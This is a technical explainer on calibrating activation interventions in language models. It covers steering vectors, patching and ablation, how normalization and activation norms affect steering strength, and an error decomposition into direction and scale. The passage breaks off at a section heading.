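# Direction and Strength in Calibrating Activation Interventions

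## What an activation intervention changes

An activation intervention changes the numbers passing between a neural network's layers while the network runs, without changing its trained weights. Researchers use these interventions on language models to shift behaviour, such as making a chatbot more or less likely to refuse a request, and to find out which internal quantities cause a behaviour. Every intervention has a direction and a size. *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau, 2026) points out that the size has had far less attention than the direction, which many published methods can find. In practice, people tune the size until the output looks right. Most of the evidence comes from open-weight models, whose internals anyone can download and edit, with roughly 1 to 70 billion parameters.

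### The residual stream and the normalization layer

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and predicts the next one. Nearly all current language models are transformers, which process the tokens through a stack of layers. An activation is the vector of numbers that the network holds at one layer and one token position. In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) describe the running vector at each position as a residual stream. It starts as an embedding of the token, and every layer adds its output, so at any depth the stream is the sum of the embedding and all earlier outputs. The vector has hundreds of entries in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones. A vector that a layer or a researcher adds to the stream stays in the sum unless a later layer cancels it.

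Each transformer block contains an attention sublayer, which moves information between token positions, and a feed-forward sublayer, which works on each position separately. With h for the activation that enters the block, the update has two steps:

m = h + Attention(Norm(h))

next h = m + FeedForward(Norm(m))

Each sublayer receives a copy of h rescaled by a normalization layer, while h itself continues along the residual stream. After the last block, the model normalizes the vector once more and converts the result into logits, the raw scores that determine the next-token probabilities.

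Many recent models use RMSNorm, which Zhang and Sennrich (2019), in *Root Mean Square Layer Normalization*, proposed as a cheaper replacement for the older LayerNorm. For an activation with n entries,

RMSNorm(h)ᵢ = gᵢ · hᵢ / RMS(h), where RMS(h) = √((h₁² + h₂² + … + hₙ²) / n).

The gains gᵢ are learned weights, one per entry. Implementations also add a small constant ε under the root for numerical stability, as in *Variance Control via Weight Rescaling in LLM Pre-training* (2025). LayerNorm, by contrast, first subtracts the mean of the entries and usually adds a learned bias at the end.

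RMS(h) is the Euclidean norm ‖h‖ divided by √n. Doubling h also doubles RMS(h), so the normalized output stays the same, which is the invariance that Zhang and Sennrich prove. *Stability of Transformers under Layer Normalization* (2025) describes this geometrically, with every output lying on one ellipsoid whose shape depends only on the gains. A sublayer therefore receives information about an activation's direction but almost none about its length. The length still determines how far the sublayer's output can turn the residual stream when the two are added.

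### Steering, ablation and patching

Steering adds a vector v to the activation during generation:

h ← h + αv

The number α is the strength, or coefficient. A positive α pushes toward whatever v represents and a negative α pushes away from it.

Directional ablation removes the part of the activation that lies along one direction:

h ← h − s(s·h)

Here s is a direction, a vector scaled to length one, and the dot product s·h is the component of h along s. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) adds a refusal direction to induce refusals and ablates the same direction, by projecting it out, to suppress them. The formula for ablation has no coefficient, so how much a token's activation changes depends on the size of its component along s, and an activation with no component along s does not change.

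Activation patching replaces the activation with the value h′ that the network computed at the same place in another run, the donor:

h ← h′

*How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) illustrates activation patching with factual recall. A researcher runs the model on "The Louvre is in" and saves the activations, then runs it on "The Colosseum is in" and overwrites a chosen activation with the saved one. If the logit for "Paris" rises relative to the logit for "Rome", that activation carries information about the landmark. The prompts share a language and sentence form, so the patch preserves information about both, whereas zeroing the activation would disturb it along with the information about the landmark.

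The choice of donor run determines what a patch tests. Copying an activation from a run that shows the behaviour into one that does not tests whether the activation is sufficient to restore the behaviour, and copying the other way tests whether it is necessary. Heimersheim and Nanda also count zero ablation and mean ablation as patches, which replace the activation with zeros or a dataset average instead of a value from a donor run. *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for studying reward models (networks trained to score answers), offers donor patching in both directions and zero ablation, but warns that zeros in particular can produce activations unlike any the network normally computes.

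Like steering, patching and ablation add a vector to the activation. Patching adds h′ − h, and ablation adds −(s·h)s. The researcher chooses the vector's size freely only in steering, which is why most calibration problems arise there.

### Building a steering vector

The commonest recipe is the difference of means. A researcher collects activations on positive examples, which show the target behaviour, and on negative examples, which do not, and subtracts the averages:

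v = μ₊ − μ₋

*Steering Language Models with Activation Engineering* (Turner, Thiergart and colleagues, 2023) introduced Activation Addition, which runs the model on a single pair of prompts, such as "Love" and "Hate", takes the difference between their activations at one layer, and adds it to the activations of a new prompt. *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition* (Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2023) averaged the difference over many pairs to reduce noise. Each pair repeats one multiple-choice question, ending once with the answer letter that matches the behaviour and once with the other letter. The method uses the activations at that letter. Since the text before it is identical, most unrelated content cancels in the subtraction.

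Later work varies how v is computed. Taimeskhanov and colleagues generate 500 responses for each set and average over all tokens of a response. For the negative set, they use either the opposite concept or text that the model generates from an empty prompt. These choices affect both the direction and the length of v, because the subtraction keeps every systematic difference between the two sets, including unwanted ones. Some papers add v without rescaling it, so α = 1 moves an activation by the full distance between the means. Others first divide v by its norm, so α = 1 moves the activation by a distance of one, which may be tiny compared with the activation's own norm.

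### Norm, angle and one coefficient

Aparin and Gaintseva (2026), in *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition*, split an activation into its norm r = ‖h‖ and its unit vector u = h/r. They then measure how well it lines up with a steering direction s by the concept score

c = u·s,

which is the cosine of the angle between the activation and s. A score of 1 means that h points exactly along s, 0 means a right angle, and −1 means the opposite direction.

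Adding αs gives an activation with

norm √(r² + 2αrc + α²) and concept score (rc + α) / √(r² + 2αrc + α²).

Both expressions contain α, and a two-dimensional example shows how they change with it. Two dimensions are enough because adding a multiple of s to h gives a vector that stays in the plane containing h and s. Let s = (1, 0) and h = (5, 12), so h has norm 13.

| α | New activation | Norm | Concept score | Angle to s |
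|---|---|---|---|---|
| −5 | (0, 12) | 12 | 0 | 90° |
| 0 | (5, 12) | 13 | 0.38 | 67° |
| 4 | (9, 12) | 15 | 0.60 | 53° |
| 11 | (16, 12) | 20 | 0.80 | 37° |
| 30 | (35, 12) | 37 | 0.95 | 19° |

Raising the coefficient from 0 to 4 increases the concept score by more than half and the norm by 15 percent, while raising it from 11 to 30 increases the score by less than a fifth and the norm by 85 percent. Increasing the coefficient therefore mostly turns the activation at low strength and mostly lengthens it at high strength. The row for −5 shows what directional ablation would do to this activation.

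The same α also affects different tokens differently. If an activation points the same way as h but is twice as long, (10, 24), adding 4 brings its score to 0.50, compared with 0.60 for h. For (−5, 12), which leans away from s, adding 4 raises the score from −0.38 to −0.08 and slightly shortens the vector. A reader therefore cannot tell from α = 4 alone how far an activation turned. *Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function* (2024) argues that a fixed α does not fully determine the effect on behaviour either, because it takes no account of how much of the target behaviour the model already shows in a given context. Some methods respond to this by rotating the activation to a chosen angle.

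### Measuring the effect and the damage

Judging a strength takes at least two measurements, one of the wanted effect and one of the harm.

The most direct measure of target behaviour is the probability of a particular answer. Panickssery and colleagues averaged the probability that the model gave to the answer matching the behaviour, using 50 held-out questions. In Llama 2 13B Chat, the vector for corrigibility (willingness to accept correction or change) raised this average from 0.57 without steering to 0.83 at a multiplier of +1, and lowered it to 0.45 at −1. Patching studies often use the logit difference, which is the logit of the right answer minus that of the wrong one. In *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, Zhang and Nanda (2023) rescale this difference so that 0 is the unpatched run and 1 is fully restored behaviour.

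Free text has to be scored by a judge, now usually another language model. Panickssery and colleagues had GPT-4 rate answers from 1 to 10 for the behaviour. *Persona Vectors in Games* (2026) uses ratings from 0 to 100, and also measures the projection of the layer-20 activation onto the steering vector. The projection takes little compute, but the vector is also added at layer 20, so a projection measured after the addition rises whether or not the text changes. That rise can confirm that the vector was added, but it is weak evidence that the intervention changed the text as intended.

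KL divergence measures how far the whole next-token distribution has moved. It is the sum over all tokens t of P(t) · log(P(t)/Q(t)), where P is the unmodified distribution and Q is the modified one. It is zero when the two distributions are identical. A large value means the intervention changed the output a lot, whether or not the change was toward the target.

Perplexity is the exponential of the average negative log-probability per token; a model with a perplexity of 10 is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely tokens. Researchers measure it either on fixed text or on the steered model's own writing. Aparin and Gaintseva measure the steered model's perplexity on 200 fixed passages from WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles, and divide it by the unsteered model's perplexity, so a ratio above 1 means that steering made the model worse at predicting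 the text. They also measure accuracy on 300 questions from MMLU, a test of general knowledge. Turner and colleagues instead used a separate model to measure the perplexity of the steered model's own writing. When they steered the 6.7-billion-parameter model OPT to continue positive film reviews negatively, the success rate rose from 0.175 to 0.432 and the perplexity of the text rose from about 9 to 24. This second method can miss repetition, because repetitive text is easy to predict and can have a low perplexity.

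Coherence ratings are closer to what a reader would notice. *AxBench* (2025), a benchmark for steering methods, gives separate scores for whether a response contains the concept, whether it follows the instruction and whether it is fluent. Without the fluency score, a steered model could do well by producing fragments related to the topic. When a single prompt covered both concept and instruction, the judge tended to overlook a missing concept as long as the response followed the instruction. Each score is 0, 1 or 2, and *Steering LLMs?* (2026) gives the formula for combining them as a harmonic mean, which is zero if any score is zero.

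The combined score can hide whether an intervention needs more or less strength. A response with concept 1, instruction 2 and fluency 2 gets 1.5, and so does one with concept 2, instruction 2 and fluency 1, although the first probably needs more strength and the second less. *Steerable by Design* (2026) keeps the concept score separate and averages the other two to measure how much steering degrades the response. *Persona Dosing* (2026) picks the setting with the strongest trait expression among those with a mean coherence of at least 75, then checks it on new questions. Both procedures depend on the judge, and only modest human evidence supports the AxBench judge prompts. According to *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (2026), five people each scored 30 responses from one model steered at one layer, and they agreed with the judge about as well as with each other.

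### Coefficients found by trial

Neither of the papers that popularized additive steering gave a rule for choosing α. Turner and colleagues called it the injection coefficient and ran a simple grid search, usually over values from 3 to 20 and layers from 6 to 24. Their showcase examples on the 1.5-billion-parameter GPT-2-XL use coefficients from 1 to 15. They acknowledged that needing to choose a coefficient and a layer made the method less convenient than prompting, but found that good settings carried over fairly well from one use to the next. Panickssery and colleagues compared layers at multipliers of −1 and +1. For open-ended text, they first tried a wider range, then narrowed it because both GPT-4 and human readers judged the writing to be worse at larger multipliers.

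Researchers still search for steering coefficients by hand. *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) tries coefficients from 1 to 20, and *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (2026) steps from 0 to 2.5 for each of 53 traits. Without the lengths of the vectors and of the activations, we can't tell which range is stronger. Taimeskhanov and colleagues still describe the choice of coefficient as "largely heuristic".

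Turner and colleagues also published some of their failures, which are more instructive than the successes. A wedding vector at a coefficient of 100 produced text that was about weddings but incoherent. This looks like a scale error, which a different coefficient on the same direction would fix. With a "Love" vector built without "Hate" as its counterpart, at a coefficient of 3, the model still wrote fluent abuse. The coefficient may have been too small, or the vector may have pointed partly or wholly the wrong way, a direction error that no coefficient would fix. One output at one strength isn't enough to tell which.

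## The geometry of what one coefficient can correct

A coefficient sets how far an intervention moves an activation along a fixed line, but it cannot change the line's direction. Simple geometry shows how much error tuning the coefficient can remove, and therefore how good the result can be.

### Splitting the error

Take the change a researcher wants and call its length 1. The intervention produces a different change, g times as long, and the cosine of the angle between the two is c. (So c is now a cosine between two changes, rather than the concept score.) The squared distance between them is

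error = 1 + g² − 2gc = (1 − c²) + (g − c)²

The middle expression is the law of cosines, and completing the square gives the one on the right. Increasing α increases g proportionally but does not change c. Tuning α can therefore reduce the scale error, (g − c)², to zero, but it has no effect on the direction error, 1 − c².

When c is positive, the best g equals c, so the best change is shorter than the intended one. Beyond that length, each increase adds more error sideways than it removes along the target. With c = 0.8, the numbers are:

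| g | Effect along the target | Off-target part | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.00 |
| 0.4 | 0.32 | 0.24 | 0.52 |
| 0.8 | 0.64 | 0.48 | 0.36 |
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| 1.25 | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.56 |
| 1.6 | 1.28 | 0.96 | 1.00 |

The lowest squared error is 0.36, and at that point the intervention delivers only 64 percent of the wanted effect. Getting the full effect requires g = 1/c = 1.25, which produces an off-target part of 0.75. A researcher who wants the full effect would therefore choose a strength more than 50 percent higher than one who wants to minimize squared error, and neither would be making a mistake. At g = 2c the error is as large as with no intervention.

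The off-target part is 0.75 times the on-target part in every row, because that ratio depends only on the angle. The ratio grows quickly as the angle widens. With c = 0.5, the best strength leaves an error of 0.75, and a strength that gives the full effect also produces an off-target part of 1.73.

If the cosine c is negative, any positive strength increases the error, so the best nonnegative strength is zero, which leaves an error of 1. A negative α reverses the vector and makes the cosine positive, so a researcher can correct a wrong sign by adjusting α alone if the sweep includes negative values. If the sweep starts at zero and only goes up, a vector with the wrong sign looks like one that doesn't work.

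### Sampling noise as a direction error

Even a good recipe gives a somewhat wrong direction when it has too few examples. Suppose the true difference of means is v, and each pair of examples gives v plus independent noise with variance σ² in each of d dimensions. Averaging n pairs divides the variance by n, so the noise remaining in the average has a squared length of about σ²d/n. In a space with thousands of dimensions, nearly all of this noise lies at right angles to v, so for the estimated vector

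cos² ≈ ‖v‖² / (‖v‖² + σ²d/n) and length ≈ √(‖v‖² + σ²d/n).

For d = 4,096, ‖v‖ = 4 and σ = 1:

| Pairs | Length of the estimate | Cosine with v | Error left at the best strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 8.9 | 0.45 | 0.80 |
| 256 | 5.7 | 0.71 | 0.50 |
| 1,024 | 4.5 | 0.89 | 0.20 |
| 4,096 | 4.1 | 0.97 | 0.06 |

With 256 pairs, the estimate has a component of about 4 along v, which is correct, and another of about 4 at right angles to v. Rescaling the estimate to the correct length of 4 reduces both components to 2.8 and leaves the angle at 45 degrees. Setting α = 0.5 gives the lowest squared error, which is still half that of the unscaled estimate.

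The formula also shows why vectors built from different amounts of data are hard to compare at the same α. Without rescaling, the 64-pair vector pushes as hard along v as the 1,024-pair vector, but its off-target part is four times as large. If the researcher first scales both to length one, the 64-pair vector pushes half as hard along v as the 1,024-pair vector.

Real activation noise is not equal in all directions. *On The Variability of Concept Activation Vectors* (2025) proves a result that allows for this, using the difference of means between a fixed set of examples and N random samples. The total variance of that difference is the trace of the noise covariance (the sum of the variances in all dimensions) divided by N. When the noise is equal in every dimension, the trace is σ²d, as above.

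Some common datasets appear to be less noisy than the worked example. In *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun (2025) built steering vectors for 36 behaviours in Llama 2 7B Chat from subsets of 15 to 150 pairs, and compared each with the vector from all 500 pairs. For most behaviours, the cosine was above 0.9 at 100 pairs and above 0.95 at 150. In the worked example, 100 pairs would give only 0.53. Pairing probably explains part of the difference, because it cancels most unrelated content.

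These cosines are slightly too favourable, because the 500 pairs include the subset and are themselves a finite sample. Under the same noise model, the squared cosine between a vector from n pairs and a vector from N pairs that include them is about

(‖v‖² + σ²d/N) / (‖v‖² + σ²d/n).

Solving for the noise changes Braun's figures only slightly. The 0.9 becomes a cosine of about 0.87 with the true difference of means, and the 0.95 becomes 0.93.

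The correction matters more when the reference sample is small. *Creativity and Hallucinations Share Mechanisms in LLMs* (2026) compares vectors from subsets of 50 word triplets with the vector from all 50. In Qwen2.5-7B, the cosine rises from 0.54 with 5 triplets to 0.97 with 40, and the paper concludes that 50 are enough for a robust estimate. But even if the samples were pure noise, the vector from 40 of them would have a cosine of about 0.89 with the vector from all 50. Assuming that the vector is an average over triplets, the reported figures imply that the 50-triplet vector has a cosine of only about 0.85 to 0.9 with the vector from unlimited triplets. A fifth to a quarter of the squared error would then remain even at the best strength.

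More data reduces this kind of error, and cleaning the vector can too. *Enhancing LLM Steering through Sparse Autoencoder-Based Vector Refinement* (2025) attributes noisy steering vectors partly to small datasets and proposes removing the noise with a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks activations down into many features, only a few of which are active at once. More data does not remove systematic differences between the positive and negative examples, because the subtraction keeps them.

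### One coefficient for inputs that respond differently

So far there has been one intended change and one actual change. In practice, a researcher applies the same α to many prompts, and they respond differently. Let k be the effect on one prompt, along the target, of steering with α = 1, and let the wanted effect be 1 for every prompt. Leaving the off-target part aside, the mean squared error over prompts is

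E[(1 − αk)²] = 1 − 2αE[k] + α²E[k²],

where E is the average over prompts. The best shared coefficient is α = E[k]/E[k²], and it leaves

1 − E[k]²/E[k²].

The remaining error is zero only if every prompt responds equally. It is 0.2 if half the prompts have k = 0.5 and half have k = 1.5. It is also 0.2 if a fifth of the prompts do not respond at all and the rest have k = 1.

Opposite responses leave a much larger error. Suppose four fifths of the prompts have k = 1 and one fifth have k = −1. Then E[k] = 0.6 and E[k²] = 1, so the best coefficient is 0.6 and an error of 0.64 remains. The majority get 60 percent of the wanted effect, while the others move by the same amount in the wrong direction and account for four fifths of the error. *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2025) reports that 29 to 43 percent of samples moved the wrong way, depending on the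 type of prompt used to build the vector, so one fifth is not an extreme assumption.

A separate coefficient for each prompt could remove all of this error by setting α = 1/k, but the controller would need the value of k, including its sign, before the model answers. In the example above, the sign alone would be enough. If the controller predicts the wrong sign on a share q of the prompts, its lowest possible error is 4q(1 − q). This is 0.64 at q = 0.2, no better than the shared coefficient, and 0.19 at q = 0.05.

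Prompts that barely respond are a problem even when k is known exactly. A prompt with k = 0.1 needs α = 10, which also multiplies the off-target part by ten. When the error includes the off-target part, even the best coefficient for each prompt leaves an error of 1 − c², where c is that prompt's own value.

It is also unclear whether a controller could infer k from the activations. In *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering*, Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured how each prompt's activation changes when the prompt also asks for a given concept, and recorded the steering strength at which Gemma-2B-IT first expressed that concept. Prompts with similar activation changes did not tend to need similar strengths (correlation −0.03, not statistically significant). A controller would not normally have access to these activation changes either.

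### The split in robots, world models and prompts

Three papers measure errors with splits of this kind. None studies steering vectors in language models, so their numbers illustrate the geometry in other settings and are not estimates for those vectors.

The robot study comes closest, because it does add vectors to activations. Gökmen, Topcu and colleagues (2026), in *Unlocking Hidden Skills of Generalist Robot Policies*, steer networks that turn random noise into a robot's next movements over several steps. They learn 64 directions and measure how far each one moves the gripper on average. To reach a target, their simpler method picks the direction whose average effect points closest to the required correction, and sets its strength by projecting the correction onto that effect. Assuming that the effect is proportional to strength, they show that the expected squared error, as a share of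 the squared correction, is

sin²θ + cos²θ · V.

Here θ is the angle between the correction and the average effect, and V is the variance of the effect across scenes divided by its squared average. When V = 0, the formula reduces to 1 − c². The formula therefore accounts for both a wrong direction and unequal responses across scenes.

The projection rule sets the coefficient to produce the right average effect, which is risky when V is large. In the example with one fifth of the responses reversed, V is 1.78, so even a perfectly aligned direction (θ = 0) would leave an error of 1.78, which is worse than no intervention. Dividing the coefficient by 1 + V reduces the error to 0.64. Gökmen and colleagues avoid much of the problem by training directions to have consistent effects and choosing only among those that do.

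On 62 simulated tasks that are hard for the robot policy π0.5, success rose from 5.3 percent without steering to 17.4 percent with the single chosen direction and 20.6 percent with an optimized combination. Gökmen and colleagues also tried random directions scaled to the same lengths as the learned ones. Success was 4.9 percent even with optimized strengths, so matching the lengths did not make up for the wrong directions. A larger set of directions should contain one at a smaller angle to the correction. Success with the single-direction method did rise from 13.9 percent with a set of 16 to 17.4 percent with 64, but it fell to 16.4 percent with 128.

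Researchers can measure c itself in latent world models, which are networks that predict how an encoded scene will change if an agent acts. A planner uses these predictions to choose actions. In *When Low Prediction Error Misleads Planning*, Min, Li and colleagues (2026) restored the same simulated state several times and ran a different action sequence each time. They then compared the predicted differences between outcomes with the real ones. They use the same formula, with g as the relative size of the predicted differences and c as their cosine with the real ones. The last column below is 1 − c², the error that would remain after ideal rescaling.

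| World model and task | g | c | Squared error | After ideal rescaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PLDM, navigation | 1.01 | 0.97 | 0.07 | 0.06 |
| DreamerV3, pushing an object | 1.00 | 0.33 | 1.34 | 0.89 |
| DINO-WM, navigation | 1.05 | 0.29 | 1.50 | 0.92 |
| PreJEPA, pushing an object | 0.71 | 0.11 | 1.35 | 0.99 |

The first three models predict differences of almost exactly the right size, but only PLDM's predictions are accurate. For the others, the best rescaling would greatly shrink the predicted differences and leave most of the error.

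Training can reduce squared error by shrinking the predicted differences without improving their direction. Min and colleagues saw this when they fine-tuned another world model to reduce squared error on the pushing task. At the longest horizon, g fell from 0.71 to 0.25, while the direction term showed no clear change. Tuning a steering coefficient to minimize squared error should also favor weak interventions when the direction is poor.

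They also compared two repairs: replacing only the predictions' directions with the true ones, and correcting only their overall size. Correcting the directions led to better rankings of candidate actions in all 12 combinations of four models and three tasks. The result on a fourth task was unclear. The comparison is somewhat unfair, since correcting directions requires far more information about the true outcomes than correcting one overall size.

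In *A Course Correction in Steerability Evaluation*, Chang, Schnabel and colleagues (2025) steered language models with prompts instead of adding a vector. They asked the models to rewrite texts and scored each text on reading difficulty, formality, vocabulary diversity and length. A request such as "harder to read and slightly longer" becomes a vector of intended changes, and the rewrite gives a vector of actual changes. Their "miscalibration" is the error along the intended change, |1 − gc| in the notation above. Their "orthogonality" is the share of the actual change that is perpendicular to the intended change, which equals √(1 − c²) and does not depend on g.

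Larger models improved mainly on miscalibration. Median miscalibration fell from 0.67 in Llama 3.1 8B to 0.46 in Llama 3.1 70B, while orthogonality improved only slightly across the Llama family and was still 0.72 in the family's best model, Llama 3.3 70B. At that value, c is about 0.70 if the rewrite moves in the requested direction at all. Scaling the movement up to achieve the full requested change would then produce side effects about as large as the change itself.

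Chang and colleagues then trained an 8-billion-parameter model by reinforcement learning on a simpler version of the task, with two text attributes. These are averages:

| Training reward | Miscalibration | Orthogonality |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 0.99 | 0.15 |
| Lower total error | 0.29 | 0.16 |
| Lower miscalibration only | 0.54 | 0.37 |
| Lower orthogonality only | 1.46 | 0.03 |

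The original model had few side effects partly because it copied 13 percent of the texts unchanged. Rewarding lower total error greatly improved the requested change but left the average side effects about the same. Rewarding only a reduction in side effects made the model worse at the requested change than returning every text unchanged, which would score 1. Training, unlike a coefficient, can change the direction of the response, so the persistence of side effects here is an empirical result rather than a consequence of the geometry.

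### Where the geometry stops being a guide

The formulas assume that doubling the strength doubles the effect, but this is not true of language models. *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs* (2026) describes how models damp small disturbances to their activations, more in some directions than in others. A vector can therefore appear to have no effect at low strength but a considerable one at higher strength. Its off-target part can respond differently to strength, and then the ratio of wanted to unwanted effects changes with α, and so does c when a researcher measures it in the output.

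The intended change in the activations is also not obvious. A natural candidate is the difference between a run that shows the behaviour and one that does not. Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026) tested this in *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* with function vectors, which are steering vectors built from the average outputs of selected attention heads. They chose one task and layer in a Qwen model and one in a Llama model, and scored effects relative to the effect of patching the final token's activation at that layer and every later one.

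| Intervention at the chosen layer | Qwen | Llama |
|---|---|---|
| Patching in the natural activation at that layer only | 0.01 | −0.02 |
| Function vector shortened to the natural change | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| Function vector at its tuned strength | 0.54 | 0.82 |

The tuned vectors were 77 times as long as the median natural change in Qwen and 26 times as long in Llama. A vector with g = 77 has a squared error of at least 5,776 relative to the natural change, yet it worked. The exact natural change at that layer had almost no effect.

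Another experiment by Shih and colleagues has a better-defined target. They fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model to track a hidden state and found a small edit that made it continue from a different state in 80 percent of cases. A function vector produced the corresponding next step in 64 percent. Its change to the activation was 2.19 times as long as the edit and had a median cosine of only 0.25 with it, which gives a squared error of about 4.7. By that measure, the function vector should have been far worse than no intervention. It is therefore safer to apply the split to measured effects on the output than to distances between activations.

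Off-target parts in the activations can also be useful. Gao and colleagues divided each steering vector into a part along the prompt's own activation change and a part perpendicular to it, and gradually removed the perpendicular part. In Gemma-2B-IT, the outputs stayed valid up to higher strengths, but the concept also took more strength to appear. Their explanation is that the perpendicular part can contain some of the target concept along with others.

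Finally, two errors of equal length can do very different amounts of harm. One may slightly change the tone of an answer while the other makes it incoherent, which is why *FishBack* (2026) measures change by the KL divergence of the output instead of by distance. Unequal harm also shifts the best strength. If c = 0.8 and squared error off the target matters four times as much as squared error along it, the best g falls from 0.8 to 0.38 and the remaining weighted error rises from 0.36 to 0.69. If off-target error matters only a quarter as much, the best g is 1.10 and the remaining weighted error is 0.12.

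## Choosing a unit for strength

A reader can tell little about the size of an intervention from a coefficient such as α = 5 without knowing the length of the steering vector and the norm of the activation.

Two models with identical behaviour can need different steering coefficients because their activations differ in length. Suppose a model uses RMSNorm, and we multiply its embeddings by ten, along with every weight through which a sublayer adds its output to the residual stream. Every activation in the stream becomes ten times as long. Each sublayer still receives the same normalized copy, so the model's predictions stay the same, apart from a negligible effect of the constant ε. But a steering vector of length 5 is now only a tenth as long relative to the activations, so its coefficient must be ten times as large to have the same effect.

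### How normalization dilutes the activation

Suppose the added vector δ is at right angles to the activation h and a times as long. By Pythagoras' theorem the sum has norm ‖h‖√(1 + a²), and the next sublayer receives

RMSNorm(h + δ) = (RMSNorm(h) + a · RMSNorm(δ)) / √(1 + a²).

The original content therefore arrives multiplied by 1/√(1 + a²), and the added content by a/√(1 + a²):

| a | Original content | Added content | Angle turned |
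|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.995 | 0.10 | 6° |
| 0.3 | 0.96 | 0.29 | 17° |
| 1 | 0.71 | 0.71 | 45° |
| 3 | 0.32 | 0.95 | 72° |
| 10 | 0.10 | 0.995 | 84° |

At a = 0.1, the sublayer receives the original content almost intact. At a = 3, it receives everything the model had computed at that position, including the topic, the grammar and the user's instructions, at about a third of its usual size. Too much strength can therefore damage the output even when the direction is perfect. Raising a from 3 to 10 increases the added content by only 5 percent but shrinks the original content by more than two thirds.

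If the vector is not at right angles to the activation, normalization multiplies the original content by 1/√(1 + 2ac + a²), where c is the concept score. With a = 0.5, this factor is 0.76 for c = 0.5 and 1.15 for c = −0.5. In the second case, the vector cancels part of the activation and shortens it, so normalization amplifies what remains, as it does after directional ablation.

### The limit at very large strength

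Taimeskhanov and colleagues prove that, as the strength grows, a transformer's output eventually stops depending on the prompt. Suppose a researcher adds αv to the activation h at some layer. The later layers add their outputs to the stream, so the activation after the last layer is

h + αv + R(α),

where R(α) is the sum of everything the later layers add. R depends on α because those layers receive a changed stream, but it cannot grow without limit. Before the learned gains, RMSNorm always produces a vector of length √n, however large α is. Sublayers with fixed weights turn inputs of limited size into outputs of limited size, so R(α) stays bounded while αv keeps growing. Dividing the sum by α gives

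v + h/α + R(α)/α,

and the last two terms shrink to zero. The final normalization removes any positive scale factor, so dividing by α does not affect its output. If W is the matrix that converts the normalized activation into logits, then

logits → W · Norm(v) as α → +∞, and logits → W · Norm(−v) as α → −∞.

The prompt affects h and R, but neither appears in the limit. Every prompt then gives the same next-token probabilities.

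The proof applies to each position separately and covers only positions that receive a nonzero vector. For LayerNorm, which subtracts the mean of the entries, the vector's entries must also not all be equal. If a researcher steers the prompt but not the generated tokens, the output at later positions may not reach this limit, although attention still brings in information from the steered positions.

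Normalization also changes the next-token distribution that the model approaches as α grows. Taimeskhanov and colleagues first analyse a simplified model without normalization, in which the logits grow in proportion to α and the probability ends up on the few tokens that the positive examples favour most strongly over the negative ones. With normalization, the logits stop growing, so the final distribution can remain spread over many tokens.

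At α = 200, the ten most probable next tokens included words related to the concept: "happiness", "joyful" and "laughter" for joy, and "cardiovascular" and "clinical" for a medical vector. Steering at middle and late layers produced tokens that matched the concept more closely. For some layers and concepts, the most probable token at certain strengths was punctuation. A vector can work mainly by changing what later layers compute, so unrelated tokens at extreme strength are only weak evidence that its direction is wrong.

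They also measured cross-entropy, the logarithm of perplexity, on a million tokens of web text, and it stopped rising at large strengths, as the limit implies. The model may have stopped responding to the prompt by the time the loss curve flattens at high α, so the flattening is not evidence that the model tolerates the intervention.

The strength at which this happens depends on how long αv is compared with everything else in the stream at the end of the network, and therefore on how much the later layers add. The theorem does not give this strength.

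### Norms across layers, models and tokens

Activation norms usually grow with depth. Measurements from 2023 put the average growth in GPT-2-XL at about 4.5 percent per layer, or about eightfold over its 48 layers. Normalization may be part of the reason, because it lets a layer reduce the influence of earlier content by adding new content with a larger norm, without having to cancel the earlier content precisely.

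At that rate, a vector as long as the activation at layer 6 is 0.27 times as long as the activation at layer 36. Adding a vector of the same length at both layers therefore makes a much smaller relative change at layer 36. A vector added at layer 6 also loses most of its share of the stream by layer 36, unless the layers in between reinforce it. Even a vector ten times as long as the activation at an early layer would be only slightly longer than the rest of the stream after eightfold growth. However, the prompt's influence could fade sooner than this comparison suggests, because the layers in between receive the original content at a tenth of its usual size and much of what they add depends on the vector.

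In *Selective Steering*, Dang and Ngo (2026) found that norms in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct grew less steadily, rising rapidly in the early layers, staying fairly stable in the middle and rising steeply near the output. Moving a fixed-length vector by a few layers would therefore matter little in the middle of this model but a lot near its end. Harmful and harmless prompts had similar norms at each depth, so norm alone would not separate them.

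Comparing layers at one coefficient can easily confuse the effect of the layer with the effect of relative strength. The problem is clearest when the researcher scales every vector to length one. A difference of means computed separately at each layer may get longer as the activations do, so at a fixed α the longer vector partly offsets the growth in the activations.

Norms also depend on the architecture. Most current models are pre-norm, meaning they normalize the input of each sublayer but add its output to the stream unchanged. Gemma 2 also normalizes the output before adding it, so learned gains largely set the length of each addition. Gemma models also multiply each embedding by the square root of its number of entries, which is 48 for the 2,304 entries in Gemma 2 2B. A length that works in a Llama model therefore doesn't indicate what length will work in a Gemma model.

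Within one prompt, the first token can distort the average. In many models a few entries of its activation become extremely large, so its norm is far greater than that of any other token. Suppose a prompt has 100 tokens, the first with norm 2,000 and the others with norm 25:

| Average | All 100 tokens | Without the first token |
|---|---|---|
| Median | 25 | 25 |
| Mean | 45 | 25 |
| Root mean square | 202 | 25 |

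The root mean square squares each norm, so a single very long activation can dominate it. In this example, "10 percent of the root-mean-square norm" is a length of 20, which is 81 percent of the norm of an ordinary token. Such outliers barely change the median. Leaving out the first token also solves the problem, as long as no other token has an extreme norm.

### Units based on the vector

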